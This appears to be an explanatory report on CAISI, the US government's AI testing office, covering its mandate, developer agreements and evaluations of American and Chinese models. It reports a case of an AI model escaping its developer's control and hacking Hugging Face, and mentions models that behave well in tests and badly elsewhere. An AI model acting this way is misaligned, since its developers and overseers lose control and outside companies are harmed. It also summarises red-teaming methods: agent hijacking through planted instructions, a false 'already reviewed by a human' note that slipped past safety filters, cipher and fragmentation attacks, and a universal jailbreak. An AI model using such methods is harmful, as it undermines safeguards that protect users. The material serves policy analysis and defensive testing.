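# The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation: national-security testing and the evaluation of Chinese AI models since 2025

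## Background: how governments test AI models, and the US AI Safety Institute up to early 2025

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's office for testing advanced AI models. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency in the US Department of Commerce. It opened in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST. It has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. The office receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story.

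The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national standards. CAISI's testing of American models, by contrast, has relied on voluntary agreements with companies, and its guidance is not binding.

### Models, agents and evaluations

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developer trains it on a large body of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers (the parameters, or weights) until it predicts the next piece of text well. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Further training turns a model into an assistant that answers questions and declines some of them. At every step, the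 model gives each possible next token a probability, and software usually picks one at random according to these probabilities. The same request can therefore produce different answers, so a single trial is weak evidence of how a model behaves.

An AI agent is a language model with tools attached. The US AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart used the following setup to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the American company Anthropic (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The testing software sends the model a prompt with the task, a list of tools and a record of every step so far. The model replies with some reasoning and a proposed action, such as a command to run. The software runs the command on an isolated virtual computer, adds the result to the record and sends the model the updated prompt. This repeats until the agent finishes or reaches the step limit.

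An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, will do or can be made to do. Many evaluations use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Cybench, a typical benchmark from researchers at Stanford University, has 40 puzzles from professional hacking competitions. In each puzzle, the contestant has to exploit a weakness to find a hidden string of text, called the "flag". The fastest human teams needed under ten minutes for some puzzles and many hours for others. In a December 2024 test, CAISI gave each model ten attempts per puzzle, with up to 100 messages per attempt, and counted a puzzle as solved if any attempt found the flag. Evaluators call this score Pass@10. It suits hacking because an attacker can usually see whether a break-in worked and try again if it didn't.

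A model's training text may include the solutions to public puzzles. A held-out benchmark, whose tasks the evaluators keep private, reduces this risk but makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

### Capability, safeguards and hijacking

Evaluators can ask what a model is able to do, whether its safeguards hold, and whether an attacker can turn it against its user. These questions need separate tests, although the word "safe" covers all of them in ordinary speech.

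Cybench measures capability, as does LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions on practical biology research. An agent that solves a task has shown that it can, but a failure may come from a poor prompt, a missing tool or too small a budget rather than a lack of ability. US AISI and UK AISI expected real users to find techniques that their own staff had missed, and they had spent far less on running the models than a person would have charged for the same work.

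Safeguards are measures to stop a model from helping with harm. Developers build model-level safeguards into the weights by training the model to refuse harmful requests. System-level safeguards surround the model, such as a filter that scans requests and blocks dangerous ones. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get an answer that the model would normally refuse to give. Rewording a harmful request is often enough to make a model comply, even if it has learned to decline the original, according to the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). Testers check safeguards by red-teaming, which means trying to defeat them as an attacker would.

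Unlike a jailbreak, which the user carries out, agent hijacking makes the user the victim. An attacker plants instructions in an email, a file or a web page, and the agent follows them when it reads them during an ordinary task. The weakness lies in how developers build agents. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains that the model receives trusted instructions and untrusted outside data as a single input, with no clear separation between them. A model that refuses every request for a bomb recipe could still be hijacked into forwarding its user's files to a stranger.

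### Open and closed weights

The leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI are closed-weight, which means the companies keep the weights private and customers use the models through the companies' services. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone with enough hardware can download, run and alter them. Publishing the weights alone does not make a model open source. In the online discussion *DeepSeek-R1: does it conform to OSAID?*, a contributor from the European Open Source AI Index pointed out that DeepSeek published its weights but kept its training data and crucial parts of the training process private.

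Publishing the weights undermines both kinds of safeguard. System-level filters run on the developer's servers, so people who run the model elsewhere have only the filters they choose to install. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model's parameters on new data, can remove them. Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek acknowledged this risk for R1, their open-weight model of January 2025, writing that a public model is "vulnerable to further fine-tuning that could compromise inherent safety protections". They rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and gave a higher rating only to R1 combined with a separate risk control system.

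Developers also cannot recall open weights once others have copies, whereas they can quickly patch or withdraw a closed model. How much this matters depends on what the model can do and what attackers already have. CAISI's guidance therefore uses marginal risk, the risk that a model adds beyond that of existing tools. Open weights also help testers, who can examine the model without asking its developer.

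### The institute from 2023 to January 2025

The Department of Commerce (2023) announced the US AI Safety Institute during an international summit on AI safety in Britain, in the same week that President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. The institute's tasks included developing standards for the safety, security and testing of models and for authenticating AI-generated content, and providing test environments for researchers. The law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) also listed algorithmic discrimination and privacy. In May 2024 Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo published a strategy based on the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science, according to NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*.

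The US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, got access to models through agreements with their developers. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum that set up a framework for the institute to examine major new models before and after their release. The institute would also work with its UK counterpart to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

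The first joint results concerned an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic saw the findings before it released the model in October 2024, and NIST published them four weeks after the release in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. On Cybench, the model solved 13 of 40 puzzles (32.5%), one fewer than the best comparison model (35%). On a benchmark of improving machine-learning programs, where 100% stands for the best human improvement, it averaged 57%, against 48% for the best comparison model. In biology, it scored well below human experts on most kinds of question. It beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it could use specialist software, so its results depended on the tools testers gave it. Publicly available jailbreaks got past the built-in safeguards in most cases.

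In December the two institutes tested OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported that o1 scored 45% on Cybench, against 35% for the best comparison model. The standard error they used is about 8 percentage points for 18 solved puzzles out of 40, so the ten-point lead is suggestive but not decisive. On the British institute's own set of 47 hacking challenges, 32 of them private, o1 had no lead. It tied with the best comparison model at 46% on "cybersecurity apprentice" tasks and scored 79% against 90% on easier ones. Both institutes warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that a model was safe or appropriate to release.

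That autumn they and Singapore's institute also tested an open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B from the American company Meta. The partners mainly wanted to learn how to run tests together, and NIST acknowledges in its account of the exercise that two of the three benchmarks were probably too easy to show differences between leading models.

Two publications followed in January 2025. One was the second draft of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's voluntary guidance for developers on misuse. The draft set out seven objectives, from identifying threats before training to disclosing how the company manages them. It covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and sexual images of children or non-consenting adults. It did not cover accidental harm.

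The other publication reported experiments on agent hijacking. CAISI used AgentDojo, a test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel booking, Slack messaging and banking. Each scenario pairs a legitimate task with a planted malicious one, and the attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task. The agent ran on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most resistant models at the time, and the strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. American and British red-teamers then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on some office tasks and testing them on others. The success rate rose to 81%, and the new attacks also worked in the other three environments. Resistance to existing attacks is therefore poor evidence that a model will resist attacks designed specifically for it.

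Repeating the attacks also raised the average success rate on a selection of five malicious tasks, from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every scenario had carried the same 57% chance on each attempt, almost every one would have been hijacked within 25 attempts. Some scenarios must therefore have been much harder to hijack than others, which can't be seen from the average alone.

The institute's early documents used "safety" broadly, to cover discrimination, privacy and faked content as well as weapons and hacking. The executive order's definition of a dual-use model, which the misuse guidance repeated, also included models that might evade human control through deception. The joint pre-deployment tests were much narrower. They covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development, plus safeguards for Claude only. The mandate of June 2025 was therefore much narrower than the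 founding documents, but the difference from the tests the institute had actually run was smaller.

### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model like o1, on January 20, 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to the presidency. DeepSeek claimed performance on par with o1 in mathematics, coding and reasoning, and offered the model through its own service at $2.19 per million output tokens (DeepSeek, 2025). It also put the weights online under the MIT License, which lets anyone modify and sell them.

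DeepSeek relied heavily on reinforcement learning to train R1. The model attempted problems in mathematics and programming, a program checked the answers, and training made the model more likely to repeat whatever had led to correct ones. Guo and colleagues reported that R1-Zero, a forerunner trained only in this way, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The final R1 reached 79.8%. DeepSeek measured these scores itself. CAISI published its tests of DeepSeek's models in September 2025.

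Investors reacted to DeepSeek without waiting for independent tests. A selloff wiped $1 trillion off US stocks, according to Fortune's *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech* (2025). Trump warned that DeepSeek was a "wake-up call" for American industry, though he also called a cheaper way of building AI "a positive".

In April 2025 the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House Select Committee on China published an investigation of DeepSeek, announced in *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025). They accused the company of sending American users' data to China, slanting answers to suit the Chinese Communist Party and training on material unlawfully obtained from American models. They also cited reports that it used Nvidia chips subject to US export controls.

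The data charge applies to DeepSeek's app and website; a company that runs the downloaded weights on its own machines does not have to send DeepSeek any data. The charge of slanted answers can also apply to downloaded copies, since they keep whatever training put into the weights. On copying, Guo and colleagues acknowledged that web pages in the training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. They denied deliberately adding such text during the "cooldown" phase of the initial training, a narrower claim than denying all copying.

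CAISI also had no agreement with DeepSeek for early access to R1, as it had for American models, so it could download the weights only when everyone else could. If its testers then found a dangerous ability or a weak safeguard, DeepSeek could not fix the copies that others had already downloaded.

Estimates differed on how soon such a model might match the best American ones. The House committee put the American lead at about three months rather than the often-cited 18, according to HSToday's *DeepSeek Exposed as CCP Tool for Espionage and Export Control Evasion*. On the shorter estimate, a dangerous ability that CAISI found in a leading American model could appear in freely downloadable Chinese weights within about three months.

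## June and July 2025: the new mandate

The US AI Safety Institute's future was uncertain in the first months of Trump's second term. The institute narrowly escaped major cuts by DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting office, and did not take part in an international AI summit in Paris in February. On May 29, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported a planned name that kept the word "safety". An early draft of the press release gave the office largely the same responsibilities as before. Five days later, Lutnick announced that the institute would instead become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

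Lutnick explained the choice that evening at a black-tie gala in Washington. He said AI safety was "sort of an opinion-based model", while the Commerce Department was "the standards department", according to The Georgetown Dish's *Washington Dresses Up for AI*. The new center, which would not regulate anyone, would be "a place where people voluntarily go" for analysis and standards, according to the event host's account in Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025).

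### Lutnick's six tasks

The formal text of the new mandate, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), makes CAISI "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing and research on commercial AI, and sets it six tasks. *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) points out that OpenAI had proposed something similar in March, which was to turn the institute into a single "front door" to the government.

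CAISI is to write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help companies develop voluntary standards. The old institute had wider aims. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, spoke in March 2024 about reducing the risks of models and about watermarking AI-generated content so that people can recognize it. Lutnick's list does not include watermarking.

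The next task is the closest to the institute's earlier work. CAISI is to make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and to lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security. The evaluations are to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". A related task is to develop methods and run tests with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the intelligence agencies and the White House science office. CAISI will need their help especially on weapons questions, since much of the knowledge needed to judge a model's answers is probably secret.

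Two tasks deal with foreign AI. The first is to compare the capabilities of American and "adversary" systems, and to assess how widely people use foreign systems and how the international competition stands. The last two assessments are closer to market research than to testing. The second task is to look for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including possible backdoors. A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only when triggered, for example by a certain phrase in the user's request.

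Lutnick also told CAISI to represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and to work with a NIST laboratory to secure "U.S. dominance of international AI standards". This task has little to do with measurement, and Nextgov described it as a new international focus. The old institute had also worked with foreign governments, but mainly on joint testing and on creating a level playing field for companies.

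In the statement, Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". It is unclear which limits he meant, because the institute's guidance was optional and companies gave it access voluntarily. In his next sentence, he promised that AI systems would "remain secure to our national security standards". Carvão (2025), writing the following day, called the language "somewhat contradictory".

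No law specifically established the mandate, so a later secretary could rewrite it as easily as Lutnick had. A year later, the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill to write the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Even so, after the second renaming, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still listed the same six tasks almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

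### The Action Plan

On July 23, 2025, the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, whose full text appears in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan has three "pillars", on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Each pillar consists of short arguments followed by "recommended policy actions". More than a dozen of the plan's recommended actions name CAISI.

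The most important ones come near the end of the third pillar, where the White House gave a reason for testing American models that Lutnick had left out. It argued that because America leads in AI, the risks in its best models are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have. On this view, testing an American model also gives early warning about Chinese ones. The amount of warning depends on the American lead, which the House committee had put at only about three months.

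The White House's AI Action Plan recommended that CAISI lead evaluations of the most capable ("frontier") models, in partnership with their developers and with agencies that have expertise in weapons and hacking. It added radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons to the chemical and biological dangers Lutnick had listed. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025), of the Institute for Law & AI, put this section first among the plan's promising recommendations and added that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out.

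CAISI shares most of its other assignments with larger agencies. It is to help the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, with a program on explaining why models give the outputs they do, keeping AI systems under control, and making them resist attack. It is also to help set standards for high-security data centers, share information about threats to AI systems, prepare for AI failures in critical services, protect American developers from spies and insiders, and collect intelligence on foreign AI projects. CAISI and the rest of NIST are to write guidelines so that federal agencies can run their own evaluations. CAISI is also to host meetings at least twice a year where agencies and researchers compare methods.

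This is a lot of work for a small office whose budget did not grow, so a task's inclusion in the Action Plan is weak evidence that CAISI's staff had time to do it. CAISI's budget for fiscal 2026 was the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). The House bill would double it to $20 million a year. Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, thought CAISI needed closer to $100 million.

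### What the White House asked about Chinese models

Only one of the actions that name CAISI also names models from the People's Republic of China (PRC). It appears in the first pillar, under a heading on free speech and American values, and directs CAISI to research frontier PRC models and, "as appropriate", publish evaluations of their alignment with "Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". It does not mention hacking, weapons, cost or general ability. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), likewise describes the passage as an instruction to test for alignment with the party's directives.

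Capability and security come under the plan's third pillar, where the White House wrote of "adversaries' AI systems" without naming a country. CAISI is to look for vulnerabilities, backdoors and malign influence arising from the use of such systems in critical infrastructure and elsewhere in the American economy. These evaluations "should include" the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign ones and the state of competition. China is plainly the main adversary in mind, so the plan covers the capability and security of PRC models, but the White House did not ask CAISI to publish its findings on those two subjects.

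CAISI has described the instruction slightly differently. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published with CAISI's first DeepSeek results in September 2025, says the Action Plan directs CAISI to "conduct research and publish evaluations of frontier models from the PRC". This wording omits "as appropriate" and the phrase about talking points and censorship. The capability and security tasks follow in a separate sentence.

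| Text | Systems | What CAISI is to assess | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lutnick's statement, June 2025 | "Adversary" systems | Capability, adoption, competition, security flaws, backdoors, malign influence | Not mentioned |
| Action Plan, free-speech section | Frontier PRC models | Agreement with party talking points; censorship | "As appropriate" |
| Action Plan, national-security section | "Adversaries'" systems | Much the same as in Lutnick's statement | Not mentioned |
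| NIST's account, September 2025 | Frontier PRC models, then "adversary" systems | No subject given for PRC models; capability, adoption, competition and security for adversary systems | Publish, with no qualifier |

The summary adds no tasks, but it makes the duty to publish look broader and more binding than it was. On a strict reading, the White House allowed CAISI to withhold all its capability and security results, so CAISI or its superiors could later decide to stop publishing them.

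The free-speech section also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its general guidance on AI risk. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, defended this at a House hearing in January 2026, saying he wanted NIST to do "advanced scientific metrology", the science of measurement, without "political rhetoric" (Roll Call, *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics*, 2026). It is awkward for an agency under that instruction to measure how closely a model follows a party line, because deciding which statements count as party talking points, and which of those are false, requires judgment that measurement can't replace.

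### What counts as a demonstrable risk

Lutnick did not define "demonstrable", and the White House did not use the word in the Action Plan. The word could set a rule about evidence or limit the subject matter.

As a rule about evidence, it requires anyone who says that a model is dangerous to describe a test that could show the danger. This is a good requirement, and it fits Lutnick's complaint about opinions. For example, the joint American and British test of o1 in 2024 replaced a vague worry about AI hackers with a specific result, 18 puzzles solved out of 40. People can disagree about whether the puzzles resemble real attacks, but they have a definite test to discuss.

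Read as a limit on subject matter, the word excludes from CAISI's work any risk that nobody has yet shown to be real. Carvão and colleagues feared this kind of narrowing. They described a security approach as "well documented and measurable, but potentially narrow", and argued that "safety" also commits a government to addressing long-term risks and preventing catastrophes.

An incident from July 2026 shows how much the two readings differ. OpenAI disclosed that it had lost control of a model, which then hacked Hugging Face, a company that provides open-source AI tools, according to FedScoop. If a CAISI tester had asked in June 2025 to study whether a model might attack an outside company without being told to, the tester would have needed a workable experiment under the rule about evidence. For example, the tester could have put an agent on a simulated network, given it an ordinary task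 that it could finish faster by breaking into a neighboring machine, and counted the break-ins. Under the limit on subject matter, the tester would have had to wait until someone had shown such behavior, perhaps until a real company was attacked.

The wording favors reading the mandate as a rule about evidence. Lutnick wrote "such as" before his three examples and told CAISI to "focus" on demonstrable risks, which leaves some room for other risks. He also spoke of capabilities that "may pose" risks. In July, the White House mentioned dangers that might arise "in the near future" and a research program on keeping AI under control. Obernolte told the House that the Hugging Face attack "underscores the urgency of CAISI's mission", so he evidently thought the mission covered it. None of this requires CAISI to study such behavior, and the office is small and may never get beyond the three named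 risks.

Even the better reading has a weakness, because the risks testers can demonstrate depend on how hard they try. In the institute's hijacking experiments of January 2025, attacks written for the specific model being tested worked far more often than the strongest existing attack. A tester who used only existing attacks would have demonstrated a much smaller risk. The rule works well when a test shows a danger, but it gives no guidance on how much searching is enough when a test shows nothing.

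Lutnick also applied the word unevenly. It applies to the evaluations he listed alongside voluntary agreements, which in practice are mostly of American models. For adversaries' systems, he asked CAISI to assess "the possibility of backdoors", which is a much lower standard. The lower standard is fair because a well-made backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears, and testers may never find the trigger. But the same reason applies to any model that behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere, whoever made it.

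### Continuity or retreat

Those who welcomed the change focused mostly on the testing. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in a statement published in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. He saw bipartisan support behind the office's survival and asked lawmakers to give it enough resources and authority. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* similarly said the office's main role looked "more or less the same", and listed guidance, voluntary agreements, evaluations and work with other agencies among the things that had carried over.

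The Business Software Alliance, a trade association for software companies, said the next day that it expected more clarity and consistency in testing and liked having one main contact in the government (BSA, 2025). The Information Technology Industry Council, another trade group, approved of the continued emphasis on voluntary testing, according to CIO Dive. The Commerce Department did not immediately answer CIO Dive's question about how the new body differed from the old one.

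Oduro (2025), a policy manager at the research organization Data & Society, criticized the new mandate in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*. Oduro objected that CAISI put industry first, whereas the AI Safety Institute had promised to work with universities and civil society as well as companies. Oduro also wrote that bias and discrimination were disappearing from the agenda, and doubted that cooperation with other countries' institutes could survive a mandate to dominate them.

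Part of what Oduro objected to began before the Trump administration and extended beyond the United States. At a NIST workshop in November 2023, she had asked that every working group of the planned institute address civil-society concerns. Instead, the one group on society and technology became a group on safety and security. Britain made a similar change in early 2025, when it renamed its own body the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

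Carvão and colleagues analyzed 10,068 public comments that the government had collected for the Action Plan. They found that nearly 94% of civil-society respondents concentrated on the public interest, responsible AI and safety, while 41% of submissions from large technology companies favored faster development with fewer limits. The figures are good evidence that organized groups disagreed with the government's direction. They are weaker evidence about the public at large, because people who write to the government about AI policy are an unusual sample.

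Carson and Oduro can both be right, because Carson was judging the tests, most of which fit Lutnick's list, and Oduro was judging the institute's broader purpose. In August 2024 NIST had described that purpose as advancing "the science of AI safety" and addressing the risks of advanced AI in general. That description could cover discrimination, privacy and faked content, none of which appears in the six tasks.

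### Testing and promotion in one office

Lutnick said CAISI would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation". Members of Congress have been equally comfortable with combining the two roles. At the January 2026 hearing, Brian Babin, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, endorsed the administration's vision of American dominance and minutes later praised NIST for "independent model evaluations that the private sector can trust" (transcript in Lima-Strong, 2026, *OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan*). Kratsios told the same hearing that the administration was defending American companies against foreign regulators, which is also one of CAISI's six tasks.

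The two jobs arguably support each other. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role in advancing AI*, which defended the original institute, held that rushing untrustworthy models to market drives customers away. If so, honest testing helps American sales, and foreign buyers have more reason to trust an American testing office that sometimes finds fault with American products. The argument is strongest for tests before release, when a company can still fix the flaws they reveal. Anthropic, for example, saw the institute's findings on Claude before it launched the model.

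It is much weaker for comparisons with Chinese models, where CAISI's superiors obviously favor the American side. In the NIST release that reported the DeepSeek results, Lutnick said "American AI dominates". His enthusiasm means that the staff knew which result he would like, though it does not make the measurements wrong. A comparison of this kind involves many choices that could tilt it, such as which American models to include, which benchmarks to run, and how much computing to allow each model.

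Outsiders can check some of those choices by repeating public benchmarks on open-weight PRC models, so a badly skewed result would be risky to publish. But they cannot repeat CAISI's private benchmarks or see evaluations that CAISI decides not to release. Neither Lutnick nor the White House gave CAISI an independent board or a fixed publication schedule, or required it to publish the comparisons that American models lose. A series of published American wins could therefore reflect the quality of the models, the selection of the reports, or both.

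## Voluntary agreements with American developers, 2025 and 2026

Anyone can pay to use a leading American model, but only after its release and with the developer's filters on. For earlier or deeper access, CAISI needs the company's consent, which it gets through a voluntary agreement. This is usually a memorandum of understanding, a document that sets out how two organizations intend to work together.

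Under the agreements described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers let government staff test models before release and keep studying them afterwards, and often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. In return, developers get the findings, which they can use to improve their products. The government learns what the models can do and where international AI competition stands. Experts from other agencies may take part, and testing can take place in classified settings. According to Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026), the company signed because tests for national-security risks depend on expertise that only governments have.

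CAISI cannot require a developer to sign an agreement, hand over a particular model, postpone a release until testing is done, or fix a flaw that the testers find.

### The work with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025

The most detailed accounts of this work come from the companies. On September 12, 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described what government testers had found in their systems.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers tests of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI gave CAISI early access so its testers could learn how the system worked. CAISI later attacked the released version and found two new security flaws. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to control the computer systems that the agent could reach during a session, and to impersonate the user on websites the user had logged in to.

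At first CAISI thought the flaws were useless to attackers because of the product's other protections. The testers then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, and the combined attack worked about half the time. A review of the software alone could easily have dismissed the flaws as harmless. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

The case is better evidence for continued testing than for testing before release, because CAISI found the flaws in a product already in use. Early access helped only indirectly, by letting the testers learn how the system worked.

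The tests with Anthropic covered its Constitutional Classifiers, system-level filters that look for jailbreaks and harmful content in conversations with a model. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), American and British testers attacked several versions of the filters before and after deployment, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

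The testers found that adding a note falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material could get it past the filters entirely. Anthropic patched this. Other attacks hid harmful requests in ciphers or broke harmful text into innocent-looking pieces, and Anthropic improved its detection of both. The testers also found a universal jailbreak, a method that works for many different harmful requests, which encoded the conversation in a way the filters missed. Anthropic redesigned the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attacks. The testers also built software that improved attacks automatically and used it to turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic was still using that result to strengthen its safeguards when it published its account.

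Anthropic gave the testers far more than a customer gets:

- prototypes of the safeguards before they went live;
- versions of the models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected;
- documents on the design of the safeguards, their known weaknesses and the exact content rules;
- the filters' scores, as the testers worked.

Testers could develop an attack on the unprotected models and then adapt it to stronger defenses. They could also see the filter's scores, whereas an ordinary attacker learns only whether the filter blocked a request. If the score dropped slightly after a change of wording, a tester knew to continue in that direction. This access makes flaws much quicker to find, so a successful attack by CAISI doesn't show that an outsider would have found it.

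Both accounts come from companies describing their own products. Anthropic reported no success rates, and it credited the American and British testers jointly, so CAISI's share of the work is unclear. OpenAI's post also describes long tests of its safeguards against biological misuse, but the British institute did those. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), which followed on September 25, contains no findings of its own and refers readers to the companies' posts.

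The companies admitted to serious flaws, though admitting a flaw does a company little harm once it is fixed. The posts are good evidence that the testers found real problems, but they don't show much about how secure the systems were afterwards. The British AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says this kind of work is meant to help governments understand the risks of AI and to help developers secure their systems. The published record is mostly about helping developers.

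### New and renegotiated agreements in 2026

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with three more developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk. NIST added that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships, the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan. A spokesperson said those agreements were continuing under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). NIST did not say when CAISI renegotiated them or which terms changed.

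By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The public has seen few of the results. NIST's list of the center's releases includes no report on an individual American model after the test of o1 in December 2024. The figure of 40 therefore gives some idea of how busy CAISI has been, but not of how thorough the tests were or what they found.

Microsoft described its agreement in more detail than NIST did. Under the agreement, Microsoft and CAISI will develop shared methods, datasets and workflows for adversarial testing, which looks for unexpected behavior and ways to misuse a system. Shared methods make results easier to reproduce and compare. But a developer that helps write a test knows what is in it, so CAISI would still need its own private tests to check whether a model had simply been prepared for the shared ones.

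By late June, Meta was the only major American developer that had still not signed an agreement, and the administration had been pressing it by email, according to a New York Times report summarized in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). *US demands Meta oversight as defense conflict escalates* (Kuo, 2026) described tense negotiations between Meta's policy team and the Commerce Department. Meta said it hoped to sign soon, according to *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026).

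### Federal purchasing and confidential tests

CAISI made two agreements of a different kind in March 2026. Neither gives it access to a developer's unreleased models.

The first was a memorandum with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other federal agencies. GSA runs USAi, a platform where agencies can try out and adopt AI systems. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) says CAISI and GSA will write guidelines for assessing a system before deployment and build tools to measure its performance afterwards. According to GSA, CAISI will help it choose and interpret benchmarks and run hands-on tests in real federal work, and the two will produce checklists for other agencies.

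This testing is more ordinary than checking whether a model can help with weapons. An agency that wants a model to summarize benefit claims needs to know how often the model gets a claim wrong, and learns little from its score on hacking puzzles. The government has more power as a customer than CAISI has as a tester, because it can refuse to buy a product that the seller won't let it examine. But neither agency has yet announced that a model must pass a test before the government buys it.

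The second agreement, signed with the nonprofit OpenMined, is for research on ways to run evaluations while the data, models or benchmarks stay confidential, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). A developer may not want to hand over its weights, CAISI may not want to reveal the questions in a private benchmark, and a hospital may be unable to share patient records. CAISI and OpenMined will use OpenMined's software, including PySyft, which lets an outsider send code to run on the owner's computers and get back only the results that the owner approves.

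NIST says such methods could measure, for example, how AI affects workers' productivity. The methods might also ease the problem with held-out benchmarks, since an outside group could in principle check a CAISI score without seeing the tasks. That would be especially useful for the comparisons with Chinese models.

### What access allows CAISI to measure

Those comparisons depend on the agreements too. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, compared an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai with three closed American models: Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CAISI tested the American models' abilities with their system-level safeguards switched off, although the public versions have them on. It did the same later that month when it and the British institute jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot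 AI (CAISI, 2026).

Suppose a test asks each model to write a program that exploits a flaw in a web browser. With the filters on, an American developer's service might block the attempt halfway through, and the evaluators would record a failure even if the model could have finished. The Chinese model runs on CAISI's own servers without a filter. Leaving the American filters on would therefore make the American models look weaker than they are and shrink their apparent lead over the Chinese model.

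CAISI's access makes the test fairer but harder to check, because outsiders who have only the public versions cannot repeat it. If an independent researcher ran the comparison on those versions and got lower scores for the American models, nobody could easily tell whether the filters or an error by CAISI explained the difference.

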